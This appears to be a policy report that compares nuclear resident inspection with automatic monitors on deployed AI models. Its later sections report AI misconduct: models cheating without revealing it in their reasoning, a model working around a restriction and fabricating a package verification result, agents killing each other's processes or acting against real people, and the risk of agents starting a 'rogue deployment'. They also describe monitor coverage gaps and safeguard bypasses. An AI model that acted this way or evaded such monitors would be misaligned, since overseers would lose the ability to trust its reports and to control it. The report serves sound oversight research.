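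A change to the "more than minor" test may matter as much as the hours. An equipment problem will generally count as a finding only if it has had an actual effect, such as causing a trip or leaving a safety system unable to work. A fault that only reduces the safety margin will be minor. Inspectors and regions had applied the old test differently, and the NRC expects the new one to be more consistent. But under the new test, an inspector who found Salem's badly lubricated latches before they stuck might have had to call the problem minor, unless the inspector could show that the breakers were already unreliable enough to count as inoperable.

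The licensee would still have to correct any violation, but the public would be less likely to read about it. NRC rules also bar inspectors from tracking or charting minor issues, although residents review trends in the licensee's own records twice a year. Crowell therefore thought it essential to keep the corrective-action team inspection, which is done by people who do not work at the site.

Reviews of the new programme are due by the end of 2028, and the Commission has told staff that they can change the inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. That protection works only if the decline shows up in the remaining inspections or the performance indicators before it causes an accident.

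### Concerns about staffing and the wider reforms

The new programme also depends on having enough experienced inspectors. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the NRC lost about 500 employees, net of new hires, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses, but by July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to identify its critical staffing needs. The losses cover many kinds of staff, so resident posts are not necessarily empty, but the Commission said it extended residents' stays because those posts were hard to fill.

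That same month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur to the NRC's chairman. They questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. Most of their specific objections concerned radiation limits, not resident inspectors, but they also asked which inspections the NRC had deferred or narrowed to make time for the reforms, and what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

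Crowell had also worried about the NRC's priorities. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. In its March 2026 decision, the Commission describes the agency's focus as shifting from oversight to licensing and directs staff to prepare regional inspectors to work on both.

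### Plants without residents

The promise of two residents per plant covers only today's large water-cooled reactors. The NRC is designing a separate oversight programme for advanced reactors, and King leaves open whether they will need resident inspectors. A small reactor that heats up slowly may need less attention, but its operators and regulator will also have less experience of how it fails.

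France and the United Kingdom oversee large reactors without American-style resident inspectors. French inspectors work from regional offices and visit different plants. The French regulator has argued that this arrangement lets them share experience and compare sites, and keeps the licensee's responsibilities distinct from the inspector's. However, they see less of any one plant's daily work.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation assigns each site an inspector who visits regularly but does not work there full time. The inspector can personally issue a notice prohibiting an activity that risks serious injury. American resident inspectors lack this power, although they are at the plant every day.

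## Audits, case reports and statistical studies: what resident inspectors catch and miss

NRC resident inspectors worked at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio, during the years when acid ate a hole in the reactor's steel lid. They knew about most of the warning signs. The NRC, its Inspector General and Congress's audit office each investigated why nobody acted on them, and their reports are the most detailed evidence of how resident inspection can fail. There is much less evidence on how often it fails or works.

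### The hole in the reactor head

The cooling water in a pressurised water reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the chain reaction. The control rods enter through tubes, called nozzles, in the lid of the reactor vessel (the reactor head). If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry crystals do little damage, but a concentrated solution can corrode as much as 4 inches of carbon steel a year.

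In March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse when it tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that workers found next to the nozzle, which went through the steel head to a thin stainless steel lining. The lining was meant to prevent corrosion, but it had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor.

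GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) adds that the lining was less than a third of an inch thick, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. The two-year shutdown cost about $640 million, including repairs and replacement power.

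The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and it left traces elsewhere in the containment building:

| Sign | Before | From late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water leaking from an unknown source | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Changing the filters on the radiation monitors | Monthly | Every week or two, and at times daily |
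| Rust on those filters | None reported | From May 1999 |

The company, FirstEnergy, mostly treated the symptoms. It cleaned the coolers, changed the filters, moved the points where the monitors drew in air and brought in portable air filters. A laboratory analysed the rust and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak, but the company did not find the leak.

The plant's licence allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources. The company later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The licence also prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel wall, but the leakage measurements could not show whether a small loss came from the vessel or from a valve.

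### What the residents saw

The residents discussed the leakage or its effects in five consecutive reports in 1999. In the last, they wrote that nobody knew where the rust was coming from and that the company planned a thorough search during the spring 2000 refuelling shutdown. The NRC has no record of checking whether the search took place, and the company appears to have carried out only its routine inspections.

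That shutdown was the residents' best chance to find the problem. In a written report in April 2000, plant staff described red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick on the reactor head, estimated their volume at about 15 gallons and attached photographs. The colour mattered because boric acid is normally white and turns red-brown when it contains rust.

The senior resident knew there was boric acid on the head but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals, but not a large amount, and was not sure which report he had read. A company official told investigators that he had shown the photographs to one of the residents. That resident did not remember them but had no reason to doubt the official, and he told GAO that he would not have thought the deposits significant at the time.

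Part of the explanation is that none of the inspectors whom the NRC task force interviewed had been trained on boric acid corrosion or on cracking in this type of nozzle. But the senior resident had investigated boric acid damage at the same plant the year before. The acid had attacked three of the eight nuts holding a valve together and completely dissolved one of them. His inspection led to a formal violation, and he thought well of the company's plans to prevent a repetition. When acid turned up on the reactor head, he assumed the company would deal with it properly.

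The resident trusted the company because of his own professional work, which is a different problem from the friendliness that the NRC's independence rules try to prevent. His work had covered plans, and the NRC never went back to check what the company did with them. Some of the staff who later dealt with the reactor head had missed the training that the company promised.

FirstEnergy began cleaning the head in April 2000 and removed the equipment after one day because of the shutdown schedule. Its newsletter reported that workers had cleaned the head successfully. Its quality assurance department praised the cleaning, though the auditors had not looked at the head or the videotape of it. In 2001 FirstEnergy also overstated to the NRC how complete past inspections of the head had been, and in 2006 it admitted to federal prosecutors that employees had misled the agency.

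Even so, the task force concluded that the residents had most or all of the facts they needed by spring 2000. Water had been leaking from an unknown source for years, and something made of carbon steel was corroding. Workers had found large deposits on the head in three successive refuelling shutdowns. The company blamed leaks from the flanges above, but that explanation was weak because a 1999 inspection had found no flange leaks. Each fact had a plausible innocent explanation, and nobody considered them together.

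### Why the regional office did not act

The residents did tell their immediate manager about the leakage, the coolers and the filters. He noted these issues repeatedly in his daily logbook for about three years, and he said that he normally raised such matters at the region's morning meeting. Most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about them, and none directed the residents to investigate further.

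In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004), the NRC's Inspector General, blamed poor communication in both directions. Bell wrote that a resident's reports had stopped with one regional manager, and that headquarters had not told the inspectors enough about its concerns over boric acid. Headquarters had been warning plants about boric acid corrosion since the 1980s. Bell argued that the inspectors would have recognised what the April 2000 report meant if they had known more about those concerns.

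The region also considered Davis-Besse a good performer and gave most of its attention to three other plants that had been through long shutdowns over safety problems. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector from November 1998 to October 1999. It received 1,422 hours of inspection in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. The manager responsible for Davis-Besse also oversaw one of the troubled plants for part of the period, and his senior engineer's post was vacant during both the 1998 and the 2000 refuelling shutdowns.

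Staff shortages probably explain some of the weak follow-up in 1999. They are a poorer explanation for April 2000, when the plant had two residents again and the evidence was in a report that both probably read. GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough, since a plant produces several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only a few.

Other inspectors missed the deposits too. A visiting inspector watched tests on the reactor head in the same week that workers filmed the acid on it, and did not recall seeing anything unusual. In 2001, a team reviewing the company's corrective-action programme selected reports from a list of one-line summaries. The summary of the April 2000 report mentioned boric acid leakage from the "weep holes" but not its colour or amount, and the team did not select the report. The NRC's inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion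 was optional. Inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use.

### The delayed shutdown

The failure to speak up in April 2000 did further harm in late 2001. Engineers had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles of a similar reactor in South Carolina, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

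*Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists the Inspector General's finding that the residents had not passed the April 2000 report to their regional managers, so headquarters staff did not have it when they decided to let the plant keep running. The Inspector General also found that the staff considered whether a nozzle might break off, but not whether acid had damaged the head itself.

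According to the trade magazine ENR, the Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the delay was due largely to NRC staff's concern about the cost to FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) replied for a unanimous Commission that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

GAO did not settle the question of motive, but it concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. The NRC believed it needed firm proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but only a shutdown could provide that proof. Its risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions.

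Senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One result was the twice-yearly review of trends that residents still carry out. The NRC also trained inspectors in boric acid corrosion and used the report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to teach them to keep a questioning attitude. Bell thought these measures focused too narrowly on boric acid and didn't address the wider communication failures. The trend review partly addresses that objection, because it gives residents a way to report a pattern of problems that each look minor.

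### Asleep at Peach Bottom

At Davis-Besse, the residents had the information but did not understand it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, workers could easily hide the problem from the residents.

In March 1987, someone told the NRC's regional office that operators were sleeping in the control room. The agency sent inspectors to watch the control room around the clock, and a week later it ordered both reactors to shut down. The NRC found that operators, including supervisors, had at times slept or been inattentive for at least five months, especially on the night shift. The resident inspectors had not discovered this. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

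An eight-hour night shift adds up to 112 hours a fortnight, so a resident inspector who spends four of those hours in the control room sees less than 4 per cent of the shift and could miss staff sleeping there. Sleepers can also wake when a visitor comes in. The rule against warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived dates from 1988.

Twenty years later, security guards at the same plant were sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. Again the warning came from an insider, a former security manager who wrote to the NRC in March 2007. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, and closed the case after Exelon reported that it could not confirm the complaint. One of the guards then filmed his sleeping colleagues. The NRC sent a special inspection team only after learning of the video from a New York television station that September.

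Both cases suggest that co-workers are much better placed than inspectors to notice misconduct that stops when a stranger walks in. A resident inspector can still help if workers know the inspector and feel able to approach them. But the NRC received the 2007 complaint in plenty of time, and its mistake was to rely on the company to investigate itself.

### Problems that inspectors caught

Failures like these lead to long public investigations. When an inspector prevents an accident, the evidence is usually a few paragraphs in a routine report, and nobody can be sure the accident would have happened.

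One such case occurred at Davis-Besse in December 1998, when the company found a leaking valve while searching for the source of its lost cooling water. It planned to repair the leak without removing the insulation around the valve. A resident asked how it would then check for boric acid corrosion, so workers removed the insulation and found a second leak that extended around three-quarters of a joint. The company repaired both leaks. The summary of the inspection report praised the company's efforts but didn't mention that the resident had prompted it to remove the insulation. NRC managers relied on these summaries to assess the plant, so the resident's success became evidence that the company was doing well.

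NRC inspectors caught a more serious problem at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The plant's plan for a severe flood relied partly on stacking sandbags on floodgates too narrow to support them. The inspectors challenged the plan, and in 2010 the agency gave the problem a Yellow rating, its second most serious. The company disputed the finding but improved its defences. In June 2011, the Missouri River surrounded the plant, which stayed safe.

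Visiting specialists do much of the NRC's work on flooding and other design questions, so Fort Calhoun is better evidence for inspection in general than for residents. The valve case is a clearer example of what a resident adds. The inspector was there when the company was deciding how much work to do, knew what acid had done to another valve a few months earlier, and could ask about it before workers finished the job.

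### Inspecting from home

During the Covid-19 pandemic, from March 2020, resident inspectors worked mainly from home and visited their plants less often. They read logs and plant data remotely and joined meetings by telephone. The NRC completed most of its planned inspections in some form, though it had to postpone exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. It came to see remote work as a useful supplement, especially for reviewing documents, but not as a replacement for watching work and walking through the plant.

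The episode is a weak test of whether presence matters. Plants also postponed maintenance, limited the number of workers on site and isolated their operators, so if inspectors had reported fewer problems, they could have been missing more or there could have been less work to go wrong. The episode also lasted only a year or two, and neglect takes much longer to do damage. A corroding reactor head would have looked much the same on the NRC's indicators whether residents were at the plant or at home.

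The older cases give a better idea of what remote inspection might miss. A resident working from home could have read the April 2000 report at Davis-Besse and looked at its photographs as easily as one on site. But nobody could have caught the Peach Bottom operators sleeping by reading records from home, because the operators were very unlikely to log it.

### Estimating the violations that nobody finds

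Case reports cannot show what share of violations inspectors miss. Inspection records also do not show it directly, because a clean report may mean either that the plant followed the rules or that the inspector missed a violation.

The economist Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used the records of more than 1,000 NRC inspections to study both how often plants break rules and how often inspectors notice. The chance that an inspector reports a violation is the chance that the plant is breaking a rule multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices if it is. If inspectors report violations on 20 per cent of visits, plants could be breaking rules 20 per cent of the time if inspectors catch every violation, or 40 per cent of the time if they miss half.

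Feinstein separated violations from their detection by estimating two equations together. The first predicts violations from features of the plant and its owner, and the second predicts detection from features of the inspection, including who carried it out. The estimates are the values that make the actual pattern of reported violations and clean reports most likely.

The method works because different inspectors visit similar plants. If one inspector reports violations on 30 per cent of visits and another on 15 per cent, and nothing about the plants explains the difference, the second detects violations only half as often as the first. Feinstein found that inspectors differed considerably and that a substantial number of violations went unreported.

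The comparison between inspectors is more reliable than the total. In the example, the first inspector might be catching every violation or only half of them, and the two reports alone are not enough to tell which. The estimate of the total therefore depends on the mathematical form Feinstein chose for the equations, and also on the plants being similar. If the NRC sends its toughest inspectors to its worst plants, and the equations do not fully allow for that, the inspectors will look more observant than they are. The inspections also predate the current oversight system and do not separate residents' work from that of other inspectors.

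In a 2013 audit, the GAO found similar variation on a larger scale. Between 2000 and 2012, the NRC's western region issued more than twice as many low-level findings per reactor as its southeastern region. Plants in the west may have been worse, but it is at least as plausible that inspectors applied the rules differently. The NRC had not analysed the reasons thoroughly.

### Does familiarity make inspectors lenient?

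The NRC has limited residents' stays at one plant for decades without good statistical evidence on how long is too long. The most relevant large study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and better-trained auditors reported more violations than those with less training.

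Factory auditors are only loosely comparable to resident nuclear inspectors. They work for private firms that need repeat business, they visit for a day or two, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed what the last audit found. Residents are public employees who learn a complicated plant over years, so familiarity could make them better at finding faults but also less inclined to look. At Davis-Besse, the senior resident's knowledge of the damaged valve should have helped him to recognise the danger to the reactor head, but his confidence in the company's response discouraged him from looking.

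### Inspecting software

Residents can see a leaking valve, but they would learn little about a computer program by walking past the cabinet that runs it. The NRC sends specialist teams to check how plants protect their digital systems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) describes how these teams work.

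A team sends its first request for documents 120 days before the visit. It uses those documents to choose a sample of systems, asks for more about those systems, and then spends a week at the plant. Two inspectors have about 70 hours on site between them. Guidance for the plants lists 147 security controls, so checking all of them on even one system would leave less than half an hour for each.

In two rounds of inspections since 2022, teams found hundreds of deficiencies. But the auditors found that the guidance did not explain clearly how to evaluate the controls, so inspectors and companies interpreted them inconsistently. The NRC's 24 qualified inspectors also had little experience, averaging about three years, and eight had less than one year.

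Inspectors will now get less practice because the NRC has changed the inspections from every two years to every three, reducing the yearly number from 27 to 19. With two inspectors on each team, the average inspector will take part in about 1.6 a year, down from 2.25. Each team has also lost one of its two outside contractors, who supply specialist knowledge.

The auditors still judged the programme able to adapt to new threats and "robust", by which they meant that it had qualified inspectors, workable procedures and enough resources. They did not measure how many weaknesses the teams miss, which would require a test such as hiding known faults in a system and counting how many the inspectors find.

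For AI, the audit is most useful as evidence of what inspecting software requires. Even for systems that plants keep isolated from the internet, the NRC needs specialists and months of preparation, and it inspects only a sample of them. Its teams check the protection around the software more than how the software behaves. If visits were three years apart, a company that replaces its AI model every few months would go through many versions between them.

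### Why the effect of residents is hard to isolate

Every operating site in the United States has had a resident inspector since 1981, so researchers cannot measure what residents achieve by comparing American plants with and without them. Comparing with earlier years helps little, because residents arrived at most plants just as the accident at Three Mile Island was prompting many other safety changes. France and Britain do not have American-style residents, but they also differ from the United States in reactor design, ownership and law.

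Comparing plants by hours of inspection can be misleading too. The NRC sends more inspectors to plants that it believes are in trouble, so more inspection tends to go with worse safety even if inspection improves safety. Davis-Besse, by contrast, got few hours because it seemed to be performing well, and it seemed that way partly because few people were examining it. Counting findings is no better, because a good resident may raise the number by noticing more problems or lower it by making the company more careful.

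Other regulators have avoided this problem by choosing inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces. This is good evidence that inspection can prevent harm, though these were occasional visits to ordinary employers, most of which had little other oversight.

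A similar trial at nuclear plants would be short of data. Serious accidents are far too rare to use as the measure, and American reactors now have only about 47 unplanned trips a year in total. Suppose the NRC gave half the reactors an extra resident inspector and this reduced their trips by 30 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about six years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the reduction were 10 per cent, it would need more than 60 years.

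The NRC has not run such a trial. King made two residents at every large plant an assumption of the 2026 review, reasoning that daily observation helps detect problems early. The review therefore compared ways of using inspectors' time and did not test whether a plant needs one, two or three residents.

Researchers could learn what residents miss by studying staffing changes that have little to do with a plant's condition, such as when a resident reaches the limit on stays and is replaced. If findings jumped soon after such replacements at many plants, that would suggest that departing residents had stopped noticing or reporting some problems. The successor's inexperience could hide part of the effect, and the extension of the limit to ten years will make these replacements less frequent. Researchers could also use unfilled posts as a comparison, provided that the NRC does not leave posts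 empty mainly at plants it already trusts, as it may have done at Davis-Besse.

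## Measured performance of automatic monitors on deployed AI

AI monitors lack the decades of operating records that support the estimates for reactor trips. Most public figures on AI monitors date from 2026, and many come from the company that built the monitor and chose the test cases.

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Delay is how long harmful activity continues before the monitor reacts. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor reads.

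### What a monitor reads and what it can do

The simplest runtime monitor is a classifier, a small AI model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write software that locks a company's files for ransom. The classifier scores the request from 0 to 1, say 0.93, for how closely it resembles the harmful examples in its training. If the threshold is 0.6, the service blocks the request. A question about restoring files from a backup might score 0.04 and go straight to the main model. The threshold works like the setpoint of a reactor trip. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch more harmful requests but also block more innocent ones.

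Other monitors watch AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its chain of thought may show which.

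A model's chain of thought is not a complete record, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would cheat, meaning reach a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tried to, often without reasoning about it in its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that monitors that read the chain of thought miss some misbehaviour and recommends using them alongside other safeguards.

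A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes. The automatic safeguard may refuse one answer, stop one of an agent's commands, or, more strongly, pause the whole task. Suspending an account goes further, because it also stops the customer's later, harmless requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes switching models as the usual response to a blocked request. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to a different model. This pause is the closest response to account suspension on the page, which does not list suspension among the automatic responses.

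### Fable 5's switch to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards removed. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers, because the model was better at attacking software than any the company had tested before and could help experts with dangerous biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a two-stage screen for cyberattacks. A "probe" screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a separate language model trained for the purpose examines the conversation. The system then combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

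Two stages greatly reduce false alarms. If a hypothetical probe flags 5 per cent of harmless conversations and the second model wrongly confirms 2 per cent of those, the system blocks only 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. But a harmful conversation that the probe misses never reaches the second model. If the same hypothetical probe catches 98 per cent of harmful conversations and the second model confirms 97 per cent of those, overall recall is about 95 per cent, lower than for either stage alone. The arrangement therefore works more like a rule requiring every channel to agree than like a two-out-of-four vote.

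Anthropic's apps send blocked Fable requests to one of the company's weaker Opus models and notify the user of the switch. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Developers who use Fable through its API instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

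The switch to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, lowers the danger without removing it, much as a power runback cuts a reactor's output without a trip. Anthropic tested its models on ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack on a known software flaw. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. A rerouted user therefore still has a capable model, but it has its own safeguards, and Anthropic had already accepted its risks for general release.

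Anthropic set Fable's threshold low on purpose. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers by Anthropic staff, calls the checks "deliberately conservative". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, and says that this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin is similar to the gap between a reactor's setpoint and its analytical limit, except that Anthropic explains it by describing types of request and gives no measured error that it is meant to absorb.

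At launch, the classifiers for one subject, the development of advanced AI models, acted without telling the user. Anthropic reversed this within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Visibility also helps outsiders measure a monitor, because users can't report false alarms they never see.

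### How much harmful use the monitors catch

The highest published recall for Fable's cyber classifiers comes from ExploitBench. Anthropic had the underlying model attempt 410 attacks on flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of them, or 99.3 per cent. But the test covered only 41 flaws, with ten attempts at each, and every attempt involved building an attack on a known flaw. The result shows that the classifiers recognise sustained and obvious attack work. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle requests that a legitimate security engineer might also make.

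Anthropic also tested the safeguards against people and software trying to defeat them. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They succeeded on two specific tasks but found no method that worked on every task. AISI's testers had more success, getting answers to single harmful questions within a few hours and, after about two more days, sometimes getting through several steps of a longer task.

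These tests indicate how much effort a determined person needs to get past the safeguards, but they don't measure recall. Converting the contest result into a miss rate of 2 in 100,000 would be wrong because the attempts were not independent, many were presumably poor, and someone who finds a method that works can use it again. AISI likewise warned against using the hours its testers spent to compare the strength of the safeguards with that of others.

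A classifier can also have excellent recall on a single known problem. Outside researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards, which led to the model's withdrawal for part of June. After the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure that applies only to that technique.

AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, therefore means little without a description of the test set. Even with one, nobody may know how closely the set resembles real misuse, because before release there are no real cases and developers have to rely on artificial ones.

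Recall can also change when a company replaces the model it monitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave agents a second task to pursue alongside their assigned one and had another model look for signs of it. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) reports that detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent was relative to the monitor. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps an old monitor therefore can't assume that the recall it measured on the old agents still applies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

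### False alarms on harmless requests

Anthropic tested Fable 5 in seven languages on prompts that covered sensitive subjects but were appropriate to answer. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of them through the programming interface and 0.49 per cent with the instructions used in the Claude app. Model switching was active during the test, so a request that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered presumably did not count as a refusal. The figures therefore measure how often users went without an answer, and the classifiers may have fired much more often.

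In a small outside test in June, an anonymous author, seconds0, asked Fable 5 to answer 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of academic exams. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36 per cent, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The sample contained far more biology than ordinary use does, so 36 per cent is not an estimate for the average user. The results are still good evidence that the false alarms were concentrated in a few subjects.

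Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people could use it for other subjects while researchers refined the classifier. The researchers then rewrote the rules that define which biology topics the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts to comment. They used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Someone asking what a blood test result means should now usually get an answer from Fable.

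Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" still respond to harmful and dual-use biology, but it gives no recall figures from before and after the change. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much the classifier improved at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much Anthropic accepted more misses. The nuclear industry faced the same question when trips became rarer, and could partly answer it by counting component failures over the same years.

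By contrast, false alarms had increased in cybersecurity, where the new classifier that blocked the reported technique also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic charges customers for some blocked requests in biology and two other categories, neither of them cybersecurity, because those categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, VKTR reported. This is the nearest figure to a false-positive rate for all subjects together, but it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block. A false-positive rate would also depend on what counts as a mistake. If a virologist asks a question for vaccine research and the system reroutes it, the virologist would consider that a false alarm, but Anthropic may count it as a correct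 decision because it intends to block dual-use virology.

The blocks also made it harder for outsiders to measure the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus.

### Delay and coverage

A classifier can block a request before the model starts to answer or stop the answer partway through. Agents are harder to stop early. In the ExploitBench test, the classifiers flagged an attempt after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. In each turn, the model might run a command or edit a file. Part of the delay may occur because the early steps of an attack can look like ordinary programming. 10a Labs, a company that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, found that the classifiers responded to the broader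 pattern once enough pieces had appeared together.

Whether 27 turns is fast enough depends on what an agent can do in that time. An agent in a test environment can do little harm, but one with access to a company's live systems might need only one command to delete a database. Reactor engineers allow for delay when they choose a setpoint. To do the same, a company would need to measure how quickly the danger grows from turn to turn, and it is debatable whether this can be measured for AI.

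Companies also monitor their own agents offline, using software that reads the transcripts after the work is done. This is too late to block an action, but it can lead people to investigate. Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic in this way. It found that Mythos 5 had worked around a restriction to finish a task in less than 0.01 per cent of the model responses checked. In rare cases, the model also invented information. In one, it could not find the code needed to confirm that a software package was authentic, so it made up the result of the check. In a separate incident, agents that had accidentally received the same workspace shut down one another's processes.

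The monitor found this behaviour 0.01 per cent of the time, but the true frequency could be higher. To find out, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor passed as normal.

Even specialists have sometimes added real-time monitoring late. AISI reported an incident in August 2026 in which agents being tested acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations.

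Fable's classifiers are meant to check every public request, along with the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Monitoring inside AI companies has been patchier. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that METR's access included the companies' most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the risk report concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

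One concern was that the monitoring missed some cloud computing jobs, which David Rein found while testing the defences from inside Anthropic for the exercise (Wiblin, 2026, *Landmark new METR report*). Rein also found that the models were too bad at important parts of the process to do meaningful damage at the time. That is reassuring about the agents of early 2026, but it is not evidence that the monitors were effective.

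Gaps like this limit recall. If a monitor reads 90 per cent of agents' work and catches 95 per cent of the harmful activity there, it catches about 86 per cent overall. The figure would be lower if harmful activity were more common in the unmonitored tenth. Coverage is also weaker when a model is used outside the company that made it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is much less able to monitor its models in other organisations than in its own.

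### When nearly every session is harmless

Even a monitor with good error rates produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions a month, 10 of which are serious attempts to do harm, and its monitor has 95 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. The monitor catches 9 or 10 of the harmful sessions but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the month's alarms would take one person more than 800 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work.

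The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real. Reactor trips were never this unreliable, since even in 1983 most of them responded to a real disturbance. A reactor running steadily at full power gives readings well below the setpoint, but a harmless request and a harmful one can use nearly the same words.

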